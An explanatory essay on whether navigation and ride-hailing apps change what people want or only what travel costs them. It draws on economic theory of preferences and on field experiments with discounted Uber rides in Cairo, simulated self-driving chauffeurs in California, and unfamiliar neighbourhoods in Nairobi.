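# How navigation and ride-hailing apps change what people choose, and what this shows about AI assistants

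## What the apps do and what counts as changing a preference

Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze plan routes and give directions, the search box in a map app lists nearby restaurants or pharmacies, and ride-hailing apps such as Uber find a driver and quote a fare. There is evidence that these services affect which places people visit, how often they travel and by what means, although most people think of them as tools for a purpose the traveller already has. It is harder to establish whether the apps change what people want, or only how easy or expensive it is to get. The same question arises about AI assistants, which advise people on a much wider range of decisions.

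In *Online influencing of travel behaviour*, Zijlstra and Huang reviewed 32 mobility apps for the Netherlands Institute for Transport Policy Analysis in 2023. Many of the apps suggested destinations, with photographs of famous buildings and views. Zijlstra and Huang asked whether the apps helped travellers satisfy needs they already had or created new desires, but they did not answer the question.

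### What the apps decide

A traveller enters a destination in a navigation app, and the app provides a route and an estimated arrival time. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* (Metz, 2022) describes the technology as a combination of satellite positioning, digital maps and route guidance. Google predicts traffic by combining live conditions with records of past speeds. On the 280 freeway in Northern California, for example, those records might show that traffic typically moves at 65 miles an hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind (2020), described a system that predicts the travel time for each stretch of road and ranks the candidate routes by arrival time before the app shows them. The driver still chooses the route, but relies largely on numbers that the app provides. A newer option, described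 in Google Research's *How we created HOV-specific ETAs in Google Maps*, lets drivers select a route that includes carpool lanes and see its arrival time.

Place search has more influence over the destination itself. Someone who types "restaurant" gets a ranked list, and people tend to pick the first result. Zijlstra and Huang point out that search engines put sponsored links in that same prominent spot, although most of the mobility apps they examined sorted results by sensible criteria such as departure time, journey time or price. Retailers also pay to have the map show their locations, which Metz says is why Waze and Google Maps are free to use.

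A ride-hailing app quotes a price and a wait. The company sets the price, whereas a navigation app mostly reports conditions it does not control. Zijlstra and Huang cite Uber as a company that practises price discrimination, charging people different prices for the same service based on what their profiles suggest they will pay.

### Four ways to change a choice

Suppose someone is deciding where to have dinner. Each place's score is its benefit, meaning how much the diner would enjoy it, minus its travel burden, which combines the money, time, effort and worry of the trip on one scale. A nearby cafe has a benefit of 6 and a travel burden of 1, so it scores 5. A restaurant across town has a benefit of 9 and a travel burden of 5, so it scores 4, and the diner eats at the cafe.

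A ride-hailing app now cuts the cost of the longer trip to 3. The restaurant beats the cafe by 6 to 5, so the diner goes across town. An observer would see a new destination, a longer journey and perhaps a new means of transport, but the diner's tastes have not changed. The diner always liked the restaurant more, 9 to 6, and had stayed away only because of the trip.

A preference here means how a person ranks outcomes when costs, information and the available options stay the same. Economists often infer preferences from what people choose rather than what they say, an approach called revealed preference. That inference goes wrong in the diner's case unless the economist also knows what happened to the fare.

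Transport researchers have long known a version of this effect on roads. Congestion deters some drivers, who travel at another time, by another route or mode, to another destination, or not at all. Metz explains that when a road gets an extra lane, some of those drivers come back, and people use the faster travel to reach places further away. Induced travel is the general term for trips or distance that people travel only because travel has become cheaper, faster or easier, and it doesn't require a change of taste. The diner's extra miles are induced travel, and if the diner would otherwise have cooked at home, the whole trip is. Zijlstra and Huang consider this the main way in which mobility apps influence people, who travel more or further because the app makes a journey quicker, cheaper or more pleasant.

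Now suppose the diner has never heard of the restaurant. It is missing from her consideration set, the few options a person thinks of when choosing. If she lives on a direct bus line and the trip costs her only 3, the restaurant would beat the cafe by 6 to 5, but she still eats at the cafe until a map search shows her the restaurant. For a diner whose trip costs 5, the listing alone makes no difference, because the restaurant still loses by 4 to 5. A cheap ride alone makes no difference to a diner who doesn't know the restaurant exists. A diner with both problems needs both the listing and the cheap ride, so an experiment that tried each one separately on such diners would find no effect either time and miss the effect of combining them.

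A diner can also know about the restaurant but misjudge how much he would enjoy it. Suppose he would enjoy it at 11 but expects only 9. At the full travel cost of 5, he stays away. If a cheap ride leads him to try it, he discovers his mistake, and from then on he is willing to go at the full travel cost, because 11 minus 5 leaves 6, more than the cafe's 5. He may instead be wrong about the journey. Someone who imagines an hour on the bus may learn from the app that it takes twenty-five minutes. An app can also make beliefs less accurate. If flattering photographs lead a diner to expect 11 from a restaurant that he will enjoy at 9, he crosses town at the full travel cost, gets 4 instead of the 5 he would have had at the cafe, and probably does not go back.

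In the last case, the benefit itself changes. This diner already knew the restaurant and correctly judged its benefit to be 9. Cheap rides take her there every week for months, and she comes to like that kind of cooking more than she used to, which raises the benefit to 11. When the discount ends and the travel cost returns to 5, she still chooses the restaurant, because its net benefit is 6 and the alternative's is 5.

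| What the app changed | Before the app | With the app | After the app has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel cost only | 9 − 5 = 4: cafe | 9 − 3 = 6: restaurant | 9 − 5 = 4: cafe |
| Consideration set (trip always costs 3) | Restaurant unknown: cafe | 9 − 3 = 6: restaurant | 9 − 3 = 6: restaurant |
| Belief (expected 9, truly 11) | 9 − 5 = 4: cafe | 9 − 3 = 6: restaurant | 11 − 5 = 6: restaurant |
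| Preference (9 becomes 11) | 9 − 5 = 4: cafe | 9 − 3 = 6: restaurant | 11 − 5 = 6: restaurant |

*The cafe scores 5 throughout.*

### Does the change last?

Three tests follow from the example: whether the change lasts once the aid is removed, whether the person foresaw it, and whether learning can explain it. On the first test, Zijlstra and Huang reserve the term "structural change" for changes that last without the app. They consider this a demanding standard, since even tapping a link may not lead to a different trip.

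Withdrawing the app does identify the diner who responded only to a lower cost, because she returns to the cafe. It identifies nobody else in the table, because people who delete the app still remember the restaurant it showed them and do not go back to underrating it. The diner who corrected a belief and the diner who acquired a taste have the same scores in every column, so no record of their trips could distinguish them.

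Even a pure cost effect can outlast the app. After a few rides, the diner may know which bus to take and no longer worry about being in an unfamiliar neighbourhood, a worry that researchers in Nairobi have tried to put a price on. If the trip without the app now costs 3.5 instead of 5, the restaurant's benefit is still 9, but its net value is 5.5, which beats the alternative's 5.

The test can also miss a real change in preference. The restaurant beats the cafe at full cost only if its benefit rises above 10, so a diner whose liking grew from 9 to 9.5 would go back to the cafe. A finer measure is the highest travel cost at which the diner will still go to the restaurant. For the diner whose benefit rose to 11, that limit was 4 before the app and is 6 afterwards. An experimenter could find the limit by varying the fare, and would then know how far the benefit had moved as well as whether it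 had passed 10, but not why it had moved.

### The case for costs over tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. When behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes rather than conclude that tastes have changed. They defended this view using four cases that seem to fit it worst: addiction, habit, advertising and fashion.

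Their best-known example answers a remark by the economist Alfred Marshall, that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. In Stigler and Becker's model the listener wants music appreciation, *M*, and produces it from time, *t*, and a stock of skill, *S*, so that *M* = *M*(*t*, *S*). Past listening adds to the skill, and skill makes each further hour more productive. The real price of a unit of appreciation is then

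price = *w* / *MP* − *A*

where *w* is the value of an hour, *MP* is the extra appreciation that another hour yields, and *A* is the value of the time that today's listening will save later. As skill builds up, *MP* rises and the price tends to fall, at least in the listener's earlier years. The listener consumes more music because it has become cheaper to enjoy. Stigler and Becker call the accumulated skill "consumption capital".

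The diner fits the model fairly easily. After a dozen visits she knows what to order and how to get a quiet table, so an evening there gives her more enjoyment than it used to. The benefit rises from 9 to 11, but her underlying taste for good evenings does not change.

Habit can be explained in a similar way, and it is another reason to doubt that a persistent choice shows a changed preference. Comparing options takes time, so people do it only now and then and stick with the last winner in between. If a comparison costs *C*, each purchase costs *p*, and the deal found last time gets worse at a rate δ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between comparisons is approximately √(2*C* / δ*p*). With a comparison cost of 5, a price of 20 and 2 per cent deterioration per purchase, that is five purchases. A researcher who checked on the diner two dinners after the discount ended might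 mistake a reluctance to compare restaurants again for loyalty.

Stigler and Becker rejected John Kenneth Galbraith's view that advertising creates wants. They argued that an advertisement changes how much consumers believe, correctly or incorrectly, a product will deliver, and so changes its effective price. On this view, a restaurant that pays for a place on the map would be influencing what diners believe about it.

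The theory predicts that a price rise will reduce a harmful addiction, such as heroin use, only a little, because each use depletes the stock of capital and the same enjoyment later takes more of the drug. A price rise should reduce a beneficial habit like music by a lot. Still, Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis can't be directly proved, and Strohmaier and Messerli object in *Preference Change* that the model of heroin use keeps tastes constant only by assuming a hidden good called euphoria and an inelastic demand for it. Such assumptions can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Heroin also acts on the brain, where any preferences a person has must reside, so it would be surprising if it left all of them unchanged. Strohmaier and Messerli nonetheless recommend trying explanations like Stigler and Becker's, because it is too easy to cite a change of preference whenever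 behaviour is puzzling.

That seems the right way to treat travel apps, because they change costs openly and by design, so it makes sense to consider costs first. If the argument is applied to all behaviour, though, the question becomes unanswerable, since someone can always attribute the rise from 9 to 11 to some invisible capital. The label also matters less for judging an app than it first appears. Whether the diner's taste or her capital grew, a discount led her to make a full-price trip that she would once have refused.

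### Did the person foresee it, and can learning explain it?

Consumption capital also suggests a way to look for foresight. In Stigler and Becker's model, a listener who knows that practice will make music more enjoyable later spends extra time on it when young. Suppose three visits are enough to lift the restaurant from 9 to 11. At the full travel cost, each of those visits scores 4, compared with 5 for the cafe, so the diner gives up 3 points. Every later dinner at the restaurant scores 6, a point better than the cafe, and by the seventh dinner the diner is ahead. Someone who foresaw this and ate out often would have started going before any app made the trip cheap, so someone who started only when the discount arrived probably did not foresee it. A more direct method is to ask diners, before the cheap rides begin, where they expect to be eating in six months at the full fare, and then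 compare their answers with where they actually eat.

Foresight separates the preference changes people entered into knowingly from those that merely happened to them, but it does not show whether a preference changed. The distinction can matter a good deal. Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user who accurately anticipated the consequences would be worse off if somebody prevented the use, but this no longer follows if the user did not anticipate them accurately. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, gives a case that is hard to classify, in which a soldier who asks for a posting to the front may want only to fight, or may hope that fighting will make him braver. A diner might likewise take cheap rides to the restaurant to acquire the taste.

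Surprise doesn't prove manipulation either, because people can't predict exactly what they are about to discover. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper about tastes that people learn from experience, describes a co-author who expected to dislike celeriac but liked it when she finally tried it. She couldn't have predicted that, and neither could the diner who underrated the restaurant, so it would be odd for him to complain that the app had tampered with his preferences.

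We therefore need to ask whether learning can explain the change. Strohmaier and Messerli use two lottery tickets to illustrate the difference between derived and fundamental preferences. A person who is indifferent between the tickets learns that the left one has won, and now wants that one. This preference is derived, because it follows from the news and an existing wish to win. A fundamental preference does not rest on any other preference, and new information is not the reason it changes. In the restaurant example, an experimenter could give a second group of diners the information (the reviews, the menu and one free meal) without the months of visits. If they rate the restaurant as highly as the regulars do, learning is enough to explain the regulars' preference.

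If only the regulars rate a place highly, the result is less clear, because some things about a place become apparent only after repeated visits. Mongin describes a farmer who once worked in the city and has returned to the country out of nostalgia. He could be addicted to country life or well informed about it. Habit and learning look much the same from outside, but timing helps somewhat to distinguish them. Most learning should happen in the first few visits and survive a long absence, while a habit should strengthen with each visit and weaken when the visits stop.

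Information can also cause a change that it does not justify. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about a death and loses all interest in social events, although the news is not a reason to avoid them. *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) formally models such cases, in which a person's experience alters which features of the options matter to them. An app that expresses every trip in minutes might conceivably do this. If travel came to bother the diner twice as much, the cafe would score 6 − 2 = 4 and the restaurant, even with the cheap ride, 9 − 6 = 3. She would choose the cafe again without having learned anything new about either place.

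### Wants that shrink to fit

All the changes of taste so far have followed from easier access, but wants can also adjust to a lack of access. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster argues that constraints may shape preferences, though economists usually treat the two as separate. He called wants that have adjusted in this way to what is possible "adaptive preferences".

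He was criticizing the utilitarian idea that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. In his title chapter he observes that, by this standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm because the fox thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he cannot have them. In his preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton adds that if wants adapted without limit, any action would satisfy them, and the theory would give no reason to choose one over another.

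Adaptation of this kind is hard to see while the constraint lasts. Suppose ride-hailing leaves the diner's town, the buses stop, and the trip to the restaurant now costs 12. The diner goes to the cafe, and over a year she comes to think of the restaurant as overrated, a 7 instead of a 9. Her behaviour doesn't change, because at a cost of 12 she would choose the cafe with either rating. The change appears only when access returns. If a ride then costs 3, she stays at the cafe (4 against 5), whereas with her old rating she would have gone across town (6 against 5). A researcher therefore has to restore an option to detect adaptive preferences, but take an aid away to detect acquired tastes.

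People can also adjust their preferences to circumstances deliberately. Stoics and Buddhists set out to want what they can have, and Elster treats that as rational planning of one's own character. The fox's preferences, by contrast, change without his awareness. Elster thought the results might also differ, with the fox devaluing what he cannot get and the planner learning to value what he can. Mongin objects that ordinary utility theory cannot distinguish these because it has no absolute zero, and the dinner example supports him. Either lowering the restaurant from 9 to 7 or raising the cafe from 6 to 8 shrinks the gap from 3 to 1 and leads to the same choices between the two. A third option, such as eating at home, would help distinguish them. If the diner values eating at home as much as before, the trouble she will take to reach the cafe instead shows whether she values the cafe more.

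### Three ways to make a goal easier to satisfy

"Making it easier for people to get what they want" can describe three different services. One is removing obstacles. A diner wants to go to a restaurant, the ride lowers the cost from 5 to 3, and she eats there.

The app can steer her towards an easier goal. The restaurant would score 6 with the cheap ride available, but the app lists the cafe first and marks it as five minutes away. She settles for the cafe, which scores 5, though she still thinks the restaurant is the better place to eat.

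It can also change what she wants. After a year of such lists, she rates the restaurant 5, and the cafe really is her first choice.

All three diners may finish the evening content and give the app five stars, so rewarding a system for satisfaction would not lead it to favour removing the obstacle over steering a diner or changing what she wants. Offering each diner both places at the same travel cost of 1 reveals a difference that the ratings don't. The diner who got the cheap ride and the diner whom the app had steered to the cafe both pick the restaurant, by 8 to 5. The diner whose wants have changed picks the cafe, by 5 to 4, but her choice doesn't show whether she learned something about the restaurant or simply stopped wanting what the app seldom showed her.

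## Experiments that made travel cheaper or easier

Researchers can measure how much price and effort limit travel by reducing either one and recording how much more people travel. Two teams made unusually large reductions. One cut the price of Uber rides in Cairo for three months, and the other gave households in California a chauffeur. People travelled much more in both places, and the Cairo data also cover what riders did after the discount ended.

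### Half-price rides in Cairo

For *The Demand for Mobility* (2023), Christensen and Osman worked with Uber to text a random selection of its recent riders in Cairo. About 2 per cent responded. Between July and December 2019 the researchers enrolled 1,373 riders and randomly assigned them to three groups. For 12 weeks one group paid half the normal fare on almost all Uber services, another paid 25 per cent less, and a comparison group paid the full price. These discounts were larger than Uber's usual promotions in Cairo, which took 5 to 10 per cent off a few rides.

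Even at half price, Uber was expensive. The normal fare was about 6 Egyptian pounds per kilometre, while a bus or metro ticket cost about 5 pounds for a trip of up to 40 kilometres. With the larger discount, a 10-kilometre ride still cost around 30 pounds, six times the bus fare. The riders were also better off than most Cairo residents. About 88 per cent had been to college, compared with 27 per cent of the city's residents, and their average income was about four times higher.

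Uber's records cover only Uber trips, so they can't be used to tell whether someone travelled further or just took a car instead of a bus. To measure all travel, the researchers asked participants to turn on Google Maps Timeline, which logs a phone's movements, and to read out their daily totals in up to four follow-up phone calls.

| | Full price | 25% discount | 50% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
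| Uber distance per week | 13.6 km | 37 km | 74 km |
| Uber trips per week | 1.5 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| All travel per week | 205 km | 227 km (may be chance) | 306 km |
| Square kilometres of the city reached by Uber in 12 weeks | 8.9 | 13.9 | 18.7 |
| Uber distance per week in the 12 weeks after the discount | 12.1 km | 21 km | 22 km |

*Distances for the discount groups are the full-price average raised by the estimated percentage effect.*

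Riders who paid half price travelled more than five times as far by Uber as the comparison group did. Their total travel, by all modes of transport, rose by 49 per cent, or 1,211 kilometres over the 12 weeks. The smaller discount more than doubled Uber use, but the increase in total travel was too small to distinguish from chance, so those riders may mostly have used Uber for journeys they would otherwise have made another way.

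The 49 per cent figure is imprecise. Its standard error alone gives a range of about 25 to 78 per cent. Riders with the discount were also somewhat more likely to answer the follow-up calls, and only about 40 per cent of the comparison group answered the last two. Christensen and Osman therefore tested how much the extra respondents could have affected the result. If they were all the heaviest travellers, removing them lowers the effect to about 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. If they were all the lightest travellers, removing them raises it to about 110 per cent. Both assumptions are extreme, and respondents looked similar in all three groups.

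Errors in the phone data probably did not create the result. In 13.6 per cent of the records, the distance a rider travelled by Uber was greater than the total distance they travelled, which is impossible. When the researchers dropped those records, the estimated effect grew.

The number of trips rose much less than the distance travelled. Half-price riders reported about 1.35 more trips a week than the comparison group's 18.6, an increase of 7 per cent, so most of the extra distance must have come from longer trips. As a cross-check, Christensen and Osman combined this increase with the 18.5 per cent increase in the length of an Uber ride and estimated that total travel rose by 26 per cent. That estimate may be more accurate, because the extra Uber rides account for only about 61 of the 101 additional kilometres a week, and some of those rides replaced other journeys. The researchers suggest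 that people also used the metro and other transport more, for return trips or for part of a longer journey.

### Fewer buses, and safer trips for women

Riders who paid half price took 1.5 fewer bus trips a week than the comparison group, which averaged 6.7, and slightly fewer taxi rides. About a third of their additional Uber trips replaced rides with other ride-hailing companies such as Careem. Overall, Christensen and Osman estimate that the distance people travelled in cars and taxis rose by 60 per cent. They found no clear fall in the distance travelled on public transport, although they had to infer that distance from the number of trips. Uber journeys that began or ended near a metro station more than tripled, so some riders were probably using Uber to reach the train.

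Women travelled much less than men to begin with, 145 kilometres a week compared with 261. With the half-price fare, women's total travel rose by 73 per cent and men's by about 30 per cent, but that difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that women increased their Uber use more than men did, with their Uber trips rising from 1.6 to 5.7 a week and men's from 1.5 to 4.8.

Safety seems to explain part of this. Before the experiment, women considered every form of transport except private cars and ride-hailing less safe than men did. During it, women with the larger discount rated their longest trip of the previous day 0.2 points safer on a five-point scale, while men's ratings did not change. The safety result is less robust than the travel result, because under the same worst-case assumptions about unanswered calls, women's ratings could have either risen or fallen.

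The largest increase in Uber use was among women who had been taking the bus and thought it unsafe. Their total travel did not rise detectably more than other women's, so they seem to have been making similar journeys by car instead of by bus. Worry makes a trip worse, and a woman who dislikes being harassed on the bus can prefer a car without any change in her tastes.

### Did riders go to new places?

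Christensen and Osman divided Cairo into squares one kilometre wide and counted how many each rider reached by Uber. Over 12 weeks, riders reached an average of 8.9 squares in the comparison group and 18.7 in the half-price group. Uber trips to or from the immediate area around a university or hospital more than tripled, but from a very low base. The average rider in the comparison group made about one university trip every four months and one hospital trip every three months.

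This could mean that cheap rides led people to new destinations, or only that they took Uber to places they used to reach by bus. Christensen and Osman acknowledge that they can't tell which, because they collected only daily totals from Timeline, not the exact locations it records, to protect participants' privacy. Half-price riders took more than three times as many Uber trips as the comparison group over the 12 weeks (about 62 versus 18), but those trips covered only about twice as many squares. Most of the additional rides therefore went to parts of the city where the rider was already using Uber. The purposes of people's longest trips also hardly changed, with work and leisure each making up nearly half.

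The increase in trip length is better evidence that destinations changed, because a longer trip usually ends somewhere different. However, a rider might also have replaced several short trips with one long one.

### After the discounts ended

Uber use in the half-price group kept growing for the first three to five weeks before it levelled off, so a one-week trial would have underestimated the effect. Christensen and Osman also ran short experiments with other riders. They told one group about a 10 per cent discount that would last a week, and gave another group the same discount without announcing it. Both groups increased their Uber distance by about the same amount, so there was no sign that people hurried to use the offer before it expired. A third group, which received an unannounced 50 per cent discount, responded much like the half-price group did in its first week, which suggests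 that the main result does not depend on who volunteered.

The discounts still affected how much people used Uber after they ended. In the 12 weeks after the experiment, when riders were paying full fares again, those who had had the 50 per cent discount travelled on average 82 per cent further by Uber than the comparison group, and those who had had the 25 per cent discount travelled 73 per cent further. The effect was much smaller than during the experiment, but if riders had responded only to the price, they should have returned to their old level of use.

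Christensen and Osman suggest that riders learned to plan their travel better as they gained experience with Uber. Half-price riders had taken about 62 trips and the 25 per cent group about 40, yet their later use was almost the same. This gives the suggestion some support, because people can learn how a service works in a few rides, whereas a habit that grew stronger with every ride should have kept the half-price group riding more. But the evidence is weak. The later estimates are imprecise, and half-price riders may have got so used to the low fare that the full price put them off, which could hide a stronger habit.

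Other explanations involve neither learning nor taste. Some riders had switched from Careem, and if they stayed with Uber, they would add to its later figures without using ride-hailing any more than before. Uber had also withheld its usual promotions from everyone in the experiment. Because those promotions depend on recent use, the three groups may have received different offers if the promotions resumed afterwards.

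A record of total travel would have helped answer this question. The researchers planned to survey participants again three months after the discounts ended, but had reached only a third of them when the COVID-19 lockdown began, and did not report the results. They also did not ask riders in advance how much they expected to use Uber at full price, so nobody knows whether the riders foresaw the change.

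### A chauffeur for a week

Driving also takes attention and effort, and some people can't drive at all. A self-driving car would remove that burden, and a pilot study in the San Francisco Bay Area imitated one by offering 13 people up to 60 hours of free chauffeur service over seven days. *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, which describes the pilot, points out that most earlier research on self-driving cars had assumed how travellers would behave or asked them about unfamiliar hypothetical situations. The sample was small, but Brenneis (2019), in *How might travelers behave with privately-owned AVs?*, thought the pilot's results pointed to a possible worst case, in which privately owned self-driving cars cause a catastrophic increase in driving.

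*Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility* (Harb, Walker and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger version of the experiment, with 43 households in the Sacramento region. The researchers chose households that differed in how much they drove, where they lived and whether anyone had difficulty getting around. According to *Glimpse of the Future*, 34 households had a chauffeur for 60 hours in one week, and the other nine had one for 60 hours in each of two weeks. The households recorded their travel on smartphones before, during and after the time they had the chauffeur.

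*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* reports that the number of trips rose by 25 per cent and the distance driven by 60 per cent. But the chauffeur was alone in the car for 85 per cent of the additional trips and more than half of the additional miles. Trips with a household member in the car therefore rose by only about 4 per cent, and the distance driven on them by less than 30 per cent.

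The empty trips add as much traffic as occupied ones, but they are poor evidence of how much people want to travel. If a chauffeur takes someone to work, drives home and returns in the evening to collect them, the car makes four journeys while the commuter makes two. Driving increased most among households with barriers to mobility and certain other groups, which is better evidence of unmet demand. People who find it hard to get around presumably had places to go before they were offered a driver.

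The chauffeur studies are much weaker evidence than the Cairo experiment. They had no randomly chosen comparison group, so the researchers compared each household with itself in other weeks. A family that saved up its errands for the chauffeur would travel less than usual beforehand and more during the service, and both changes would exaggerate the measured effect. The Cairo riders did not rush to use a small discount, but 60 hours of free driving is far more tempting. Some households may also have gone out for the novelty.

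The service was also free, whereas the owner of a self-driving car would have to pay for the vehicle and its energy. Hall (2026) reported in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, a review of the evidence, that rides with Waymo, a driverless taxi company, cost 31 to 41 per cent more than comparable trips with Uber or its rival Lyft.

A longer study might have found a larger effect. People in Cairo needed several weeks to adjust to cheaper taxis, even though taxis were already familiar, and a week with a chauffeur is too short to lead anyone to sell a car or move house. Hall estimates that car ownership takes perhaps three to five years to respond to ride-hailing, and that changes in where people live and how cities use land take decades. The 60 per cent figure is a sign that the effect could be large, not a forecast.

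### What the extra travel was worth

Both experiments suggest that people wanted to travel more than they did, and that money, effort and fear had been stopping them. If so, cheaper travel should have made them better off, and Christensen and Osman tried to estimate by how much.

The average fare was about 5 pounds per kilometre. A rider with the half-price fare who did not change her travel would have saved about 34 pounds a week on the 13.6 kilometres she already travelled by Uber. Any additional rides were worth something between the discounted fare and the full fare to her, because she took them only once the price fell. Even if each of them was worth almost the full fare, her gain could not exceed the discount on all 74 kilometres, about 189 pounds.

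Christensen and Osman estimate the gain at 167 pounds a week, which is near the top of that range and about 14 per cent of the average participant's income. Their estimate for the 25 per cent discount, 132 pounds, is harder to accept because the same reasoning gives a maximum of about 47. It is more certain that participants gained than how much they gained. The gain was probably largest for women who took the bus and felt unsafe on public transport, at an estimated 438 pounds a week, although the plausible range is 65 to 812.

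When a discount causes a large increase in rides, many of the added rides must have been worth less to the rider than the normal fare, so a strong response to price does not mean that riders valued every additional trip highly. Christensen and Osman calculate that Uber riders in Cairo gained 43 cents in benefit beyond the fare for every dollar they spent, compared with $1.60 in an earlier American study.

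The experiment was also too small to affect traffic. To estimate the effect of halving ride-hailing prices for everyone, the researchers built a model in which more car travel slows traffic, which discourages some of the new trips. Under their preferred assumptions, congestion rises by 21.7 per cent, riders gain benefits worth 5.2 per cent of Cairo's economic output, and the additional costs of congestion, pollution and accidents equal 0.6 per cent of output.

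These numbers differ between versions of the paper. Christensen and Osman's May 2023 draft put the benefits at 4.3 per cent and the costs at 1 per cent, while a later abstract by Christensen, Nino and Osman gives 6.1 and 0.7. The *Journal of Political Economy* has accepted the paper, according to the Economic Research Forum's profile of Adam Osman. The benefits exceed the costs in all three versions, but the predicted congestion comes from a model. Hall reports that studies of Uber's arrival in cities find an average effect on congestion close to zero.

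Gains even close to this size are a good reason not to treat every change in travel as harm to the traveller. A woman who takes an Uber because the bus frightens her is doing what she already wanted to do, and a service that left her behaviour unchanged would have been less useful to her. The calculation assumes that her choices reflect stable preferences, so it can't show that a ride she takes out of habit six months later is good for her. It also counts only the effects on riders, who are mostly well off. Traffic and pollution from their rides affect everyone, including the people still on the bus.

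## Experiments on unfamiliar places, new routes and displayed travel times

Christensen and Osman found that the Cairo riders travelled further when rides became cheaper, but could not tell whether the riders went anywhere new. In *The Effect of Exposure*, Dean, Kreindler and Mbonu (2026) sent casual workers in Nairobi to neighbourhoods the workers had never visited, and measured how much pay people would give up to avoid such places.

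The workers lived in three low-income areas. The typical participant had been in Nairobi for 13 years but had never been to about half of the neighbourhoods within 75 minutes of home. Most participants had heard of nearly all of these places but could name a landmark in only about a third.

### Paid work in an unfamiliar neighbourhood

The job was to carry an air-pollution sensor to a particular neighbourhood, stay outdoors there for an hour or two and bring it back. The researchers randomly assigned the 799 people who began the three days of paid training to train either in three neighbourhoods they already knew or in three they had never visited. A guide travelled with each trainee, pointed out landmarks, explained the task and then left the trainee to work alone for an hour and find the way back. Neither the trainees nor the guides knew that the study was about familiarity.

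Three days of paid work followed. Each morning, half of the participants answered seven questions, each of which offered two versions of the job in different neighbourhoods, with different pay and hours. One question, picked at random, determined where they worked that day, so they had a reason to answer honestly. From the answers, Dean and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a job mattered. Leaving out some minor terms, the result was

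value of a job = 0.85 × *familiar* + 0.29 × *trained there* + 0.83 × *trained there and new* − 0.24 × *kilometres* − 0.58 × *hours* + 0.76 × *pay*

The first three items are 1 if they apply to the neighbourhood and 0 if they don't, and pay is in hundreds of Kenyan shillings. Dividing 0.85 by 0.76 gives the familiarity premium, the pay people would give up to avoid a place they have never visited. It was 112 shillings, or 22 per cent of the median daily wage. Workers would also have travelled 3.5 kilometres further, or worked more than an hour longer, to avoid an unfamiliar neighbourhood.

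One visit removed the aversion to unfamiliar neighbourhoods. Training in a new neighbourhood was worth 109 shillings, on top of a smaller boost that training gave to any neighbourhood, familiar or not. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the 109-shilling effect exactly matches the original aversion, and the ratio between the two could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.36. About a third of the people sent to a "new" neighbourhood said afterwards that they had been there before, so the experiment probably underestimates the effect of a true first visit.

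The premium is a large sum of money, but familiarity changed only a minority of decisions. In a simpler version of the analysis, workers were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to pick a neighbourhood if they already knew it.

### Why one visit was enough

Learning what the neighbourhoods were like should not by itself make workers keener on new places on average, provided their expectations were accurate. Suppose workers think an unfamiliar neighbourhood is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8 to them, so they value it at 6. After a visit, half of them value it at 4 and half at 8, and the average is still 6. If the average rises, something else must have changed. Dean and colleagues propose that a first visit has a drawback, of size *c*, that later visits don't have. Before the first visit, the neighbourhood is worth 6 − *c*, and afterwards it is worth 6 on average.

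However, the workers had been too pessimistic about finding casual work in unfamiliar neighbourhoods and about the safety of travelling there, and most of that pessimism disappeared after one visit. Some of the effect could therefore have come from correcting their mistaken expectations.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers told workers each morning of the training where they would be going that day and then, before they set out, asked which jobs they would want three days later. Knowing the destination gave workers no new information about its quality, so those who avoided it because of a low opinion should still have avoided it. Those who dreaded only the first visit should have become more willing to choose it, because they could now expect to have made that visit by then. Workers' choices shifted by about 63 per cent as much as they did after an actual visit (95 per cent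 interval: 29 to 100 per cent).

Workers therefore foresaw much of the effect. Dean and colleagues conclude that a one-time cost explains roughly half to two-thirds of the premium and that mistaken beliefs may explain some of the rest. The test would be invalid if workers had treated the training location as a recommendation, but the researchers had told them a computer picked it at random.

It is less clear why workers wanted a premium to go somewhere new. Getting lost is not a good explanation, because only 6 per cent of workers did so and they were no more likely to do it in new places. The round trip to a new neighbourhood took at most 15 minutes longer. Fear may have contributed. The premium was somewhat smaller when workers felt sure the journey was safe, but that difference could be due to chance, and a sizeable premium remained. Dean and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate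 how difficult a first visit will be, or that an unfamiliar place is tiring because it requires more attention.

### Did the workers' preferences change?

Dean and colleagues describe the result as an effect on preferences, by which they mean the choices people make between two jobs. The first visit mainly made the place easier to go back to, so most of the effect is not a change of preference in the strict sense. The workers resemble the diner who stopped worrying about an unfamiliar neighbourhood after a few rides and found the trip easier, but didn't like the restaurant any more than before.

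The simplest reading is that workers disliked first visits both before and after the experiment, and had fewer of them left to make. If the visits had instead changed workers' tastes, by making them dislike unfamiliar places less, those who had visited three new neighbourhoods should have become keener on a fourth. The researchers found a small effect in that direction, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An hour is also too short to form a habit.

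The treatment was a paid visit with a guide, whereas an app can only suggest a visit. Workers had already heard of most of the neighbourhoods, so they would have learned little from seeing the names in search results. The researchers also offered everyone paper directions, so a lack of directions does not explain why workers stayed away. A feature such as live bus tracking might make a first trip less worrying, but the researchers did not test that.

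### Places that come to mind

A suggestion may have more effect on someone who would not otherwise think of the place. Dean and colleagues tested this with the other half of the participants, who received no list of options. A surveyor told them that each neighbourhood had a one-in-four chance of having a job that day and asked them to list where they would like to work, in order of preference. They would get a job in the first neighbourhood on their list that had one.

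Participants in the study almost never turned down a job, wherever it was, so if they left a neighbourhood off the list, they probably hadn't thought of it. They were much more likely to list familiar neighbourhoods. In one version of the researchers' model, the difficulty of thinking of an unfamiliar neighbourhood was as much of an obstacle as an extra 10 kilometres of travel.

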